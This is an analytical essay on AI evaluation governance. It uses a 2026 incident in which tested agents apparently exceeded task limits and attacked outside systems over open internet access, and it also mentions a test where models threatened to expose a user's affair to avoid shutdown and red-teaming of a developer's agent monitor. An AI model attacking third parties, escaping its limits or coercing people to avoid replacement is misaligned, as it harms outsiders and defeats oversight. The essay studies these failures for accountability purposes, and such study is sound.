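AISI gave several causes. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outside systems alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

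The remaining cause was that AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and, it admitted, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

This admission best fits the case of a growing hazard, because AISI kept the same kind of access while the models changed. In May 2026, AISI published research showing that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. AISI therefore knew the hazard was growing, and it already restricted network access more finely in all its other evaluations, but it had not yet done so in the one kind of test where it left the internet open.

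There is less evidence for the other explanations. AISI mentions no written rule that staff had stopped following, and the internet access was deliberate and standard, so practical drift is a poor fit. Cost or workload pressure may have contributed, since finer controls take work to build, but AISI lists neither as a cause.

It gave realism as its reason for open access. Evaluators' reputations depend on realistic tests, so the wish for realism might push them towards the limit of safety, much as the wish for a faster crossing pushed the ferry company. Rasmussen did not describe this pressure, and one incident is not enough to justify adding it to his model.

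Normalisation of deviance would require a warning sign that AISI had examined and accepted.

### The earlier alert

Four days before the incident began, AISI had described a possible warning sign in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model under test used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems, so by that account the event was a near miss.

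AISI published this account on 21 July 2026 without giving the date of the alert or naming the model. The alert therefore happened on or before that day, and it could have been days or many months before the incident.

The length of the interval affects how to judge AISI. If the alert came in mid-July, staff may have had no time to reconsider internet access before the next exercise. If it came in winter and staff reviewed it, then approved months of further tests with the same access, their conduct would look more like NASA's.

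In both events, AISI had set up at least some of the tasks wrongly, the agent had internet access, and a security alert revealed the problem. The first agent attacked AISI, while the later ones acted against outsiders. After the first event, AISI took steps to secure its own systems further, fixing the weakness it had found, and continued testing. This is how NASA treated the O-rings, but it is also how competent organisations treat most faults.

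AISI's other work that year makes it hard to accuse the institute of general neglect. In March it published a benchmark for testing whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it described putting an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, and admitted that the agent had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. In early July it reported using AI models to search that platform for security mistakes. All three projects mainly concerned containment and AISI's own systems, which held in July. The danger to outsiders came through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose.

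AISI may have treated the alert as a lesson about defending itself and missed what it implied for everyone else. But AISI also warned in the same post that a single attempt on surrounding infrastructure could cause significant harm, so at least some staff had thought about the wider danger. AISI has not said in either of its two accounts whether the people who set up the July exercise knew about the alert. It admits that it was slow to reconsider a risk. Outsiders would need the date of the alert and a record of how staff responded to tell whether they had come to accept a warning sign.

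### What a clean record can prove

People reasonably trust a practice that has worked many times. Some simple arithmetic shows how far that trust should go.

Suppose every run of a test has the same chance, *p*, of causing harm, and that no run affects another. The chance that *n* runs all cause no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to about 5% when *pn* equals 3. So after *n* harmless runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. If *p* were higher than that, *n* harmless runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

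The upper bound on the failure rate is 3% after 100 trouble-free runs and 0.3% after 1,000. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger's last launch, so by the same rule the failure rate could still have been as high as about 12%.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If a test causes harm once in every 10,000 runs on average, an evaluator has about a 61% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of completing 5,000 runs without incident. From those runs, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about six in 10,000, which is six times the true rate. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without incident, but at the true rate, the evaluator would have about a 95% chance of causing harm at least once in that many runs.

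All of this assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which does not hold when a new model arrives. An evaluator might have 3,000 trouble-free runs on older models, which justify an upper bound of 0.1% on those models' failure rate. If it then tests a model that misbehaves in nine of 43 runs (21%), as Mythos 5 did at AISI, the new rate is more than 200 times the old bound.

Even models tested in the same week can differ this much. Taken together, the five models that caused no trouble at AISI had 44 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 7% on their rate, a third of the rate for Mythos 5. The count of runs starts again at zero for each new model. Staff may have good reasons to expect a new model to behave like its predecessors, but they have to argue for that separately, because the number of past runs cannot establish it.

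The runs must also be independent of one another. AISI's were not, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so one failure could make another more likely. The 21% figure therefore roughly describes what happened in July and is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere.

An evaluator also can't know that a run was trouble-free unless someone has checked it. AISI discovered the July activity because one run triggered an alert, and it found the rest by searching the records of all the other runs. It then began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Until an evaluator does such an audit, its clean record may include failures that nobody noticed.

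Finally, the calculation covers how often failures happen, not how much harm each one does. AISI similarly noted in its July post that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same.

### Is drift only visible afterwards?

Critics can object that people call a reasonable trade-off "drift" once it has gone wrong. AISI had a good reason to allow internet access, since testing an agent without a real attacker's tools can give false assurance. AISI also described its settings as common practice in the field. If no agent had misbehaved in July, few people would now call the same decision drift.

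On 5 August, the day after AISI published its report, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the agents' attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given the open internet access and the missing filters. He may be right, but he judged the settings after learning the result.

Rasmussen's own work supports part of the objection. He observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After any accident, investigators will easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. He also thought that a company in a competitive market has to work near the edge of accepted practice to succeed. If only an accident can show where the limit of safety is, saying that an organisation drifted over the limit adds nothing to saying that it had an accident.

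The outcome alone cannot establish drift. AISI's admission that a review did not happen "quickly enough" is somewhat stronger evidence, because the review could have been late even if every agent had behaved perfectly. But AISI also made this admission after the incident, and "quickly enough" is hard to assess without knowing when the review was due.

The two explanations, trade-off and drift, differ in what people knew and decided at the time. In a trade-off, someone recognises the risk and accepts it for a reason, whereas in drift that reason no longer applies or the safeguards have weakened, and nobody has made a new decision. An evaluator could show the difference by writing a short record before the test.

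### What to write down before a test

For a risky setting such as open internet access, a useful record would state:

- who outside the organisation could come to harm, and what the evaluator expects to learn by taking the risk;
- which models the decision covers, and on what evidence, including how many past runs staff actually checked;
- which events would require staff to stop and reconsider;
- when the decision expires, and who has to renew it.

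Suppose staff renew the decision before testing a new model, give their reasons, and then have an accident. The record would show that they made a trade-off that turned out badly, and outsiders could judge whether their reasons were good enough. If the decision instead expired and staff kept testing without a review, their practice would have drifted, even if nobody was harmed.

The expiry date is the most useful item because it requires so little foresight. A list of stopping events that matched what the agents did in July would have been much harder to write in June than it is now. A rule that every permission lapses when a new model arrives doesn't require staff to predict such events. It would have required AISI's staff to make a new decision about Mythos 5 before giving it internet access. They might well have approved it, and the record of that decision would then be evidence against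 the charge of drift.

Keeping a formal record of decisions can fail to prevent an accident. NASA formally accepted the O-ring problem repeatedly and still lost Challenger. To detect normalisation of deviance, the record must show the original limit next to each new one, so that a reviewer sees the total change and not just the latest step.

The same record could show pressure on cost and workload if it included the staff hours spent watching each run. This is close to Rasmussen's recommendation to identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people doing the work, which he thought was the most promising way to manage risk. He argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding a wide margin that people will reduce under pressure. Practical drift is harder to detect on paper. Staff may fill in the form according to the manual and then do something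 else, so someone has to watch a test.

Some of this information has to come from developers, who decide whether an evaluator may switch off their filters. After the incident, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and how it sets expectations for monitoring and stopping a test. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has said that it will no longer grant internet access by default and that staff must justify it. If staff date each justification and list the models it covers, a reviewer can check whether the next decision was still in force when the test began.

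## Ceremonial compliance and how to recognise it

Staff at an evaluation body could date every justification for internet access, list the models it covers, and still never turn down a request. Every request may have been reasonable, or staff may decide first and write the justification afterwards because reviewers expect to see one. The latter would be ceremonial compliance, which means carrying out or displaying a safety procedure in a way that earns legitimacy but does not serve the procedure's purpose.

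Compliance drift starts with a procedure that works and then gradually stops working. A ceremonial procedure may never have worked at all.

### Why organisations adopt procedures that do little

The classic explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. It starts with a society's shared ideas about what a properly run organisation looks like, for example that it has a personnel office, a safety committee and an annual plan. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "myths" because people accept them without checking whether they work in a particular case, although some do.

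An organisation that adopts the expected procedures gains legitimacy, which brings it money and stability and makes it more likely to survive, whether or not the procedures improve its work. But general rules often suit a particular job badly, and rules from different sources can contradict each other. If the organisation followed them all strictly, its work would suffer, and if it openly dropped them, it would lose legitimacy. So it keeps the procedures and shields its everyday work from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

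This arrangement lasts only while nobody examines it closely, so Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid inspection and to rely on everyone assuming that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith.

Inviting outside evaluators can itself become ceremonial, something an AI company does because people expect it of a respectable organisation. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. At a hospital, for example, they might check that a quality procedure exists and that staff signed the forms, which tells them little about whether patients recovered. Staff learn to produce records that auditors can check. Power called such audits "rituals of verification"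 because they reassure people who cannot see the work, even when they reveal little about it.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling: a gap between policy and practice, where people do not follow the rule, and a gap between means and ends, where they follow it but it does not achieve its purpose. Suppose an evaluation body requires a second researcher to review every report. If the second researcher signs without reading, the gap is between policy and practice. If the researcher reads every page but checks only the formatting and arithmetic, the gap is between means and ends, because staff have followed the rule but nobody has asked whether the test could have detected a dangerous ability.

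An inspector who watches people work can discover that nobody reads a report, but would not notice that a carefully done review achieves nothing. Bromley and Powell thought this second problem was becoming more common, because closer monitoring makes it harder for organisations to ignore rules but does not make the rules effective.

These are theories about organisations in general, and none of their authors studied AI evaluators.

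### Fraud, incompetence and honest effort

An evaluation body might wrongly report that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The staff may have invented the results, which is fraud, or lacked the skills to design the test, which is incompetence. Skilled staff may also have used the best available method in good faith, but it did not measure what they thought it did.

In ceremonial compliance, staff carry out an evaluation mainly so that they, or the developer, can say that it took place. The staff may still be truthful and very able, and every sentence in their report may be accurate. One way to recognise ceremonial compliance is to watch what people do when they learn that a procedure does not work. Researchers who wanted to know the answer will change the procedure, but people who wanted legitimacy have little reason to, because the procedure still provides it.

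Many "scheming" evaluations, which test whether AI models secretly pursue aims their users don't want, seem to be honest efforts with weak methods. In a July 2025 paper, researchers at the UK's AISI wrote that many of these evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known test, researchers at Anthropic gave models a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the chatbot down. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Lead author Aengus Lynch told Transformer that the team had closed off the models' other options one by one, although a model could always accept being replaced.

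Critics thought the result revealed little about how models normally behave. Defenders replied that it showed what models could do under pressure and that the researchers had described the set-up openly. AISI acknowledged that its criticisms did not apply to every study and praised the control condition in one. Its researchers then began to state their hypotheses before designing experiments. People who only wanted to be seen testing would have had little reason to argue publicly about whether the tests worked.

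A weak test that was adopted in good faith becomes ceremonial if the developer learns that it cannot detect the danger but keeps citing it as evidence of safety.

### Probative blindness

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) examines safety work that does not change what anyone believes. It points out that people often use the same activity both to find out how safe something is and to show others that it is safe. Regulators tend to assume that an activity that can demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. An activity that would not have revealed danger is "probatively blind", and gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems can justify.

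To find examples, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities that preceded four well-documented failures. They counted an activity as blind if someone carried it out, people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and it did not change the organisation's beliefs. They excluded cases in which an activity revealed the danger but people failed to act, which is a different problem from relying on tests that could not have revealed it.

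One of their cases was the Boeing 787. The Japanese company GS Yuasa scanned every battery it made for the aircraft and rejected fewer than 1% of them. After two of the batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found the scanner's resolution was too low to show the defects it was supposed to detect. An AI evaluator that puts too little effort into elicitation makes a similar mistake.

The cement for sealing the well at Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, went through four laboratory tests. The first three showed that the mixture was unstable, but people blamed the tests rather than the cement. The fourth finished after workers had pumped the cement into the well, so its result could not have influenced the decision to use it.

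Confidence in a finding can also grow as it passes from one organisation to the next. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a battery cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread. Thales used this conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Each review seemed to add support, but the only properly documented experiment was that nail test. If an AI developer's system card cites an evaluator's narrow result, and a court or regulator then cites the system card, the evidence is still only that one result.

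Rae and Alexander suggested seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- They care more about complying with rules than about learning what the risks are.
- They regard an analysis as successful if it finds no problems.
- Managers want certainty and reassurance.
- The team lacks the skills, information or staff to find problems.
- The people analysing safety work apart from those who design or operate the system.
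- Nobody has the time or money to fix a problem, or admitting one would damage someone's reputation.

Frontier AI evaluation meets several of these conditions. An evaluator with five days before a release has little time to find a problem, and the developer has little time to fix it. The industry also often describes outside testing as a way to support claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says third-party assessments can confirm evaluations or claims, although it also values their independence and expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator can honestly confirm a claim only if it was equally prepared to refute it.

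Rae and Alexander presented the seven conditions as cautious hypotheses. They chose failures because investigators had studied them in detail, and did not compare them with successful projects. The conditions are common in organisations that never have a disaster. Rae and Alexander also warned that people can see how activities fail to change beliefs only in hindsight.

### Two questions to ask before an evaluation

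An evaluator can avoid relying on hindsight by identifying, before the test starts, which result would change the decision and who would act on it. The French institute INESIA gives similar advice to evaluators short of time or money.

A good answer might be "If the model completes any of the three hardest tasks, the head of deployment will postpone the release until new safeguards pass the same test." A poor answer would be "The company will take the results into account," because no result could show that the company had broken that promise.

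A test can meet this standard even if it changed nothing, just as a smoke alarm that stays silent for ten years may be working perfectly. It meets the standard if it would have flagged a problem had there been one. Some arithmetic shows how much this affects the value of a pass.

Let *p* be the probability, judged before the test, that a model is dangerous, and let *m* be the probability that a dangerous model would pass. If safe models always pass, a model that passes is dangerous with probability *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

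Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model can break into company networks. A thorough test misses this ability 20% of the time, so a pass lowers their estimate to about 2%. A rushed test that allows ten minutes per task misses it 95% of the time, so a pass lowers their estimate only to about 9.5%. If the developer announces both results in the same words, the second announcement will give readers false assurance.

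Evaluators rarely know *m*, but they can estimate it by planting a fault and seeing whether their own test detects it.

An outside evaluator often cannot say who would act on a result, because the developer makes that decision. It can still ask the developer who would act and at what threshold, and publish the reply or the refusal. Research that aims only to understand a model does not need to be tied to a decision, as long as nobody later presents it as a safety check.

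People can also answer the questions ceremonially, for example by setting a threshold that no model will ever reach. Rae and Alexander suggested checking for this by counting how often safety work leads to a significant change in a design or in how people operate it. A low count does not prove that the work is ceremonial, since the systems may be safe. But an evaluator whose findings have never delayed or changed anything should be able to describe a finding that would.

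### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

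The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the case with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Of the three, QinetiQ had the role most like that of an outside AI evaluator.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He judged that its representatives deliberately did not tell the ministry how many there were at the meeting where the ministry accepted the work. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to that meeting, and then supported signing off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

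Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. Rae and Alexander quote a passage from the review that describes the safety case as an opportunity to document "the high level of corporate confidence in the safety of the Nimrod aircraft".

For this exercise, both questions had good answers only on paper. An unresolved fire hazard should have stopped the ministry from accepting the safety case, and an independent adviser was there to object. But about 70% of the hazards lacked a proper conclusion and the ministry accepted the safety case anyway, so it is hard to name a result that would have changed its decision. The adviser could not have acted on the reports because it had not read them.

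QinetiQ's approval is a clear example of a gap between policy and practice. BAE Systems' silence, if Haddon-Cave was right that it was deliberate, was closer to deception than to ceremonial compliance. He also found a lot of plain incompetence. Someone who looked only for fraud, or only for box-ticking, would therefore have explained only part of what went wrong with the safety case.

Haddon-Cave investigated after the crash, and hindsight makes any earlier mistake look worse. But a visitor in 2004 could have asked whether QinetiQ had read the reports, and the answer would have been damning even if XV230 had not crashed.

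He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people preparing them would look for danger. Rae and Alexander thought a new name for a common practice would cause confusion, but they agreed that the language people use affects what they look for.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

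The audits report "impact ratios", which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

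These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software and correctly reach different answers. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have kept a bad result private. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

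The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* reports that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though they could not establish why. This suggests, but does not prove, that employers mainly published favourable audits.

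It is hard to identify an audit result that would change a decision under this law. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a terrible result and continuing to use the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Its designers hoped that applicants would use the audits to avoid biased employers. But trained students often failed to find the reports, and those they found explained too little for an applicant to make an informed choice.

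Yet the audits did have consequences for employers. A low ratio could help a federal regulator or an applicant's lawyer build a discrimination case, which gave employers a reason to hide it. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Applicants learned very little from the public display of the audits, but employers could learn enough to change their minds, and a result that an employer paid for and then hid was probably informative.

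The number of published audits later grew. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, but it was still unclear whether anyone was checking them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations.

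The Comptroller's staff found potential problems rather than proven violations. This is still unusually good evidence of a weak check, because two teams examined the same documents and the weakness came to light without a disaster. The city's reviewers could have acted on what they found, since the law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but their reviews were unlikely to find much.

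The department's staff had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so practice did not match policy. The cause could be indifference, but it could equally be a lack of staff or technical skill. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### When no company response is visible

The best evidence on whether anyone acts on frontier AI evaluations comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

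Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate company response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

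They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on policy, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

This standard is strict, and a company could behave responsibly and still fail it. It might have fixed the problem without announcing it, because details of a security weakness can help attackers. It might have announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, or discovered the problem in its own tests months earlier. Some companies may have had good reasons to think a finding was wrong. The researchers rightly concluded only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify.

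The 86% figure also covers only published reports, which are just part of evaluators' work. When an evaluator tests a model privately before release, the developer may fix a fault before anyone writes about it, leaving no public finding to count. Companies may respond to private findings more often than to public ones, or they may find private findings easier to ignore, and the 86% figure doesn't show which.

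The figure also does not show that the evaluators did poor work. They produced the 179 findings, so their tests could evidently find problems, and few of them have any power to make a company respond. If a company read a finding, believed it and did nothing, Rae and Alexander would not call the evaluation blind, because it gave the company the knowledge it needed.

The public is in much the same position as the students in New York. It cannot tell a company that quietly fixed a fault from one that ignored it. Brundage and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem, in which outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. This uncertainty could benefit a company that wanted evaluations only for show, while one that took them seriously would get little credit.

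### Do legal mandates help?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries that AI companies may test their models for show, to reassure the public, and argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

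New York's experience seems to support O'Shaughnessy. Many employers looked for ways to avoid being covered by the law, and those that complied often published tables with hardly any explanation. Military regulations also required the Nimrod safety case.

But Bauer-Kahan's claim was about strong requirements, and New York's were weak in most respects. Employers decided whether the law covered them, no audit result, however bad, barred a tool from use, and the city mostly waited for complaints. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules also left auditors to decide how to gain access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work*, which drew on interviews with experts and practitioners, including some auditors, concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. New York is good evidence that a vague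 mandate produces little effort, but weaker evidence of what a demanding one would do.

Europe could repeat part of this mistake. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A developer that wants to do the minimum could interpret "appropriate" as a few days with the public version of a model.

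The voluntary alternative has not obviously done better. The Belfer researchers studied a period when developers were mostly free to ignore outside findings, and could document a proper response to only 14% of the significant ones. They concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in industries such as aviation and medicine, could make developers respond more consistently. They did not test this prediction, and no study has yet compared similar AI companies with and without a mandate.

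Stricter rules also give people more reason to manipulate the results. *Null Compliance* recommends considering a legal minimum for impact ratios, while admitting that any minimum would be somewhat arbitrary. It also cites long-standing research showing that measurements become less reliable when important decisions depend on them. If a law banned the release of any model that scored above 50% on a hacking test, a developer would have a strong incentive to produce a model that scored 49%. Without such a limit, the developer would have less reason to cheat, but the test might not affect the release.

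On this evidence, a mandate's requirements matter more than its existence. A law that only requires an audit makes ceremonial compliance easy. A better law would have the regulator decide which systems it covers and would set minimum conditions for access and time. It would also require a written, public response to every serious finding and name an official who can act if the response is inadequate. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists adds that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. This would make it riskier to do the minimum, though it would not remove the conflict of interest when a company pays its own evaluator.

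California's recent laws meet only some of these conditions. The state's November recommendations would go further by giving an official authority to act on a bad result, which the White House accord does not require. Each company that signed the accord could state publicly, before its first external audit, what finding would make it delay a release and who would make that decision.

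## What happens to reforms after a failure

An organisation that has just failed in public has a strong reason to display new safety procedures, whether or not they work. A pessimistic argument about reform starts from there:

1. A failure leads politicians, clients and journalists to demand action they can see.
2. New offices, rules and reports are easier to show than a lower risk of another failure.
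3. People stop paying attention as time passes without an accident.
4. Nobody outside the organisation checks whether the measures work.

The procedures then tend to stay in place while the work goes back to how it was, which is a form of decoupling. This does not always happen, since staff who believe in a new procedure may keep following it when nobody is watching, and any of the four premises can be false in a particular case.

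Nearly all the evidence on what happens to reforms over time comes from spaceflight, drug companies and submarines. No AI evaluator has yet operated under the 2026 reforms for more than a few months.

### From Challenger to Columbia

Six days after Challenger exploded in January 1986, President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate. It told NASA to create a safety office with authority over safety work throughout the agency and independence from the programmes it oversaw. The head of the office would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the faulty booster joint and created the office.

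The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that the head of the safety office had never received the direct authority the commission wanted, and that safety staff still got their funding from the programmes and centres they were supposed to check. During Columbia's flight, engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff attended the meetings and did not challenge the managers' conclusions.

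The board also judged that several habits from before Challenger had come back, including schedule pressure and what the earlier commission had called a "silent safety program". Managers had sent staff a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004, their target date for launching a section of the space station.

NASA's reforms failed in two ways. Old habits returned after a period of improvement, as the pessimistic argument predicts. But the safety office never got its full authority or secure funding. That weakness was there from the start, so someone who examined NASA in 1988 could have found it before attention faded.

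Tight budgets contributed to the relapse, as did fading attention inside NASA. The purchasing power of the shuttle's budget fell by around 40% in the decade before the Columbia accident, and the board held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the strain. A safety office funded by a programme will struggle when that programme is short of money, even if its staff remember the last accident well.

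NASA received two safety warnings years before the Columbia accident. In 1990, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office reported that the agency lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. After an electrical fault during a 1999 launch, a team independent of the shuttle programme reviewed it and warned NASA against accepting risks merely because earlier flights had succeeded. Neither group could make NASA act. The claim that nobody checks is therefore false for NASA, and a more accurate claim would be that nobody with the power to stop the work was checking.

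### Who faces demands for action

Dramatic failures bring demands from outside the organisation. The US Navy started a new safety programme within two months of losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963, and the Challenger space shuttle disaster led to a presidential commission.

Less dramatic failures often lead to no reforms. In October 2002, foam from the shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank hit one of its boosters, but the mission succeeded. NASA kept flying and put off dealing with the foam. Two missions later, another foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

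In 2026, AI developers faced the strongest demands. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September about AI agents acting beyond human control, and much of the discussion was about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to face the same liability as manufacturers of faulty products. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord as unenforceable. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, appeared as a witness and asked for more public reporting of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

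Evaluators faced milder pressure. Irregular, the security company that tests models' hacking ability, declined to give details when reporters asked whether its faulty test had affected clients other than the three already known (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents.

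This premise is therefore weaker for AI evaluators than for NASA. They face less demand for visible action, so they have less reason either to make a show of reform or to carry it out.

### What is easy to show

An organisation can announce a new rule the day it adopts it, but it takes much longer to show that the rule has made accidents less likely, especially if they were already rare.

The rule may also address the wrong kind of failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts 11 past compliance failures, in industries including nuclear power and finance, into three categories. In institutional failures, executives did not commit to compliance or did not give staff the means to achieve it. In procedural failures, an organisation's training and internal procedures did not match its policies. In the rest, a person failed to follow an established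 process or an automated system failed to perform as intended. A new written policy might help with an institutional failure but would do little about poor training or a faulty automated system.

Even a serious technical safeguard can have weaknesses its owner does not know about. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research reported on three weeks spent trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had a real monitoring system and was presumably trying to make it work, but outsiders would have learned nothing about these vulnerabilities if it had only announced that the system existed.

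A measure can be both effective and visible. A rocket company that fixes a faulty engine tests the repair publicly at its next launch, because anyone can see whether the rocket reaches orbit. An AI evaluator's reports get no such test. If the evaluator gives false assurance about a model, the mistake may come to light only after someone has misused the model, or never. Containment breaches are easier to notice, but AISI's agents acted on the live internet for up to three days before an alert revealed their activity. The premise therefore applies most strongly to reforms meant to make an evaluator's conclusions more accurate.

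### Do organisations forget?

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied whether drug companies learn from serious errors and later lose what they learned. In their account, a company focuses on safety after a serious error and makes fewer errors for a time. Goals such as efficiency and innovation then compete for attention again. The company gradually forgets the lessons, and errors increase until another serious one restarts the cycle.

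They tested this account on data that followed companies over time and found the oscillation they had predicted. This is better evidence of a general pattern than NASA's history, because they did not start from one famous relapse. But the study was observational and covered a single industry. Errors can rise for reasons other than forgetting, such as a riskier set of new drugs, and researchers cannot directly observe what a company's managers are thinking about.

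Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found more hopeful results. They studied how past successes and failures affected the chance that an organisation's next launch would fail, among organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lost its value more slowly. They also learned more from larger failures.

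Desai used the space shuttle as an example. The foam strike on Atlantis led to little investigation, but the loss of Columbia led to a long one and 29 recommendations.

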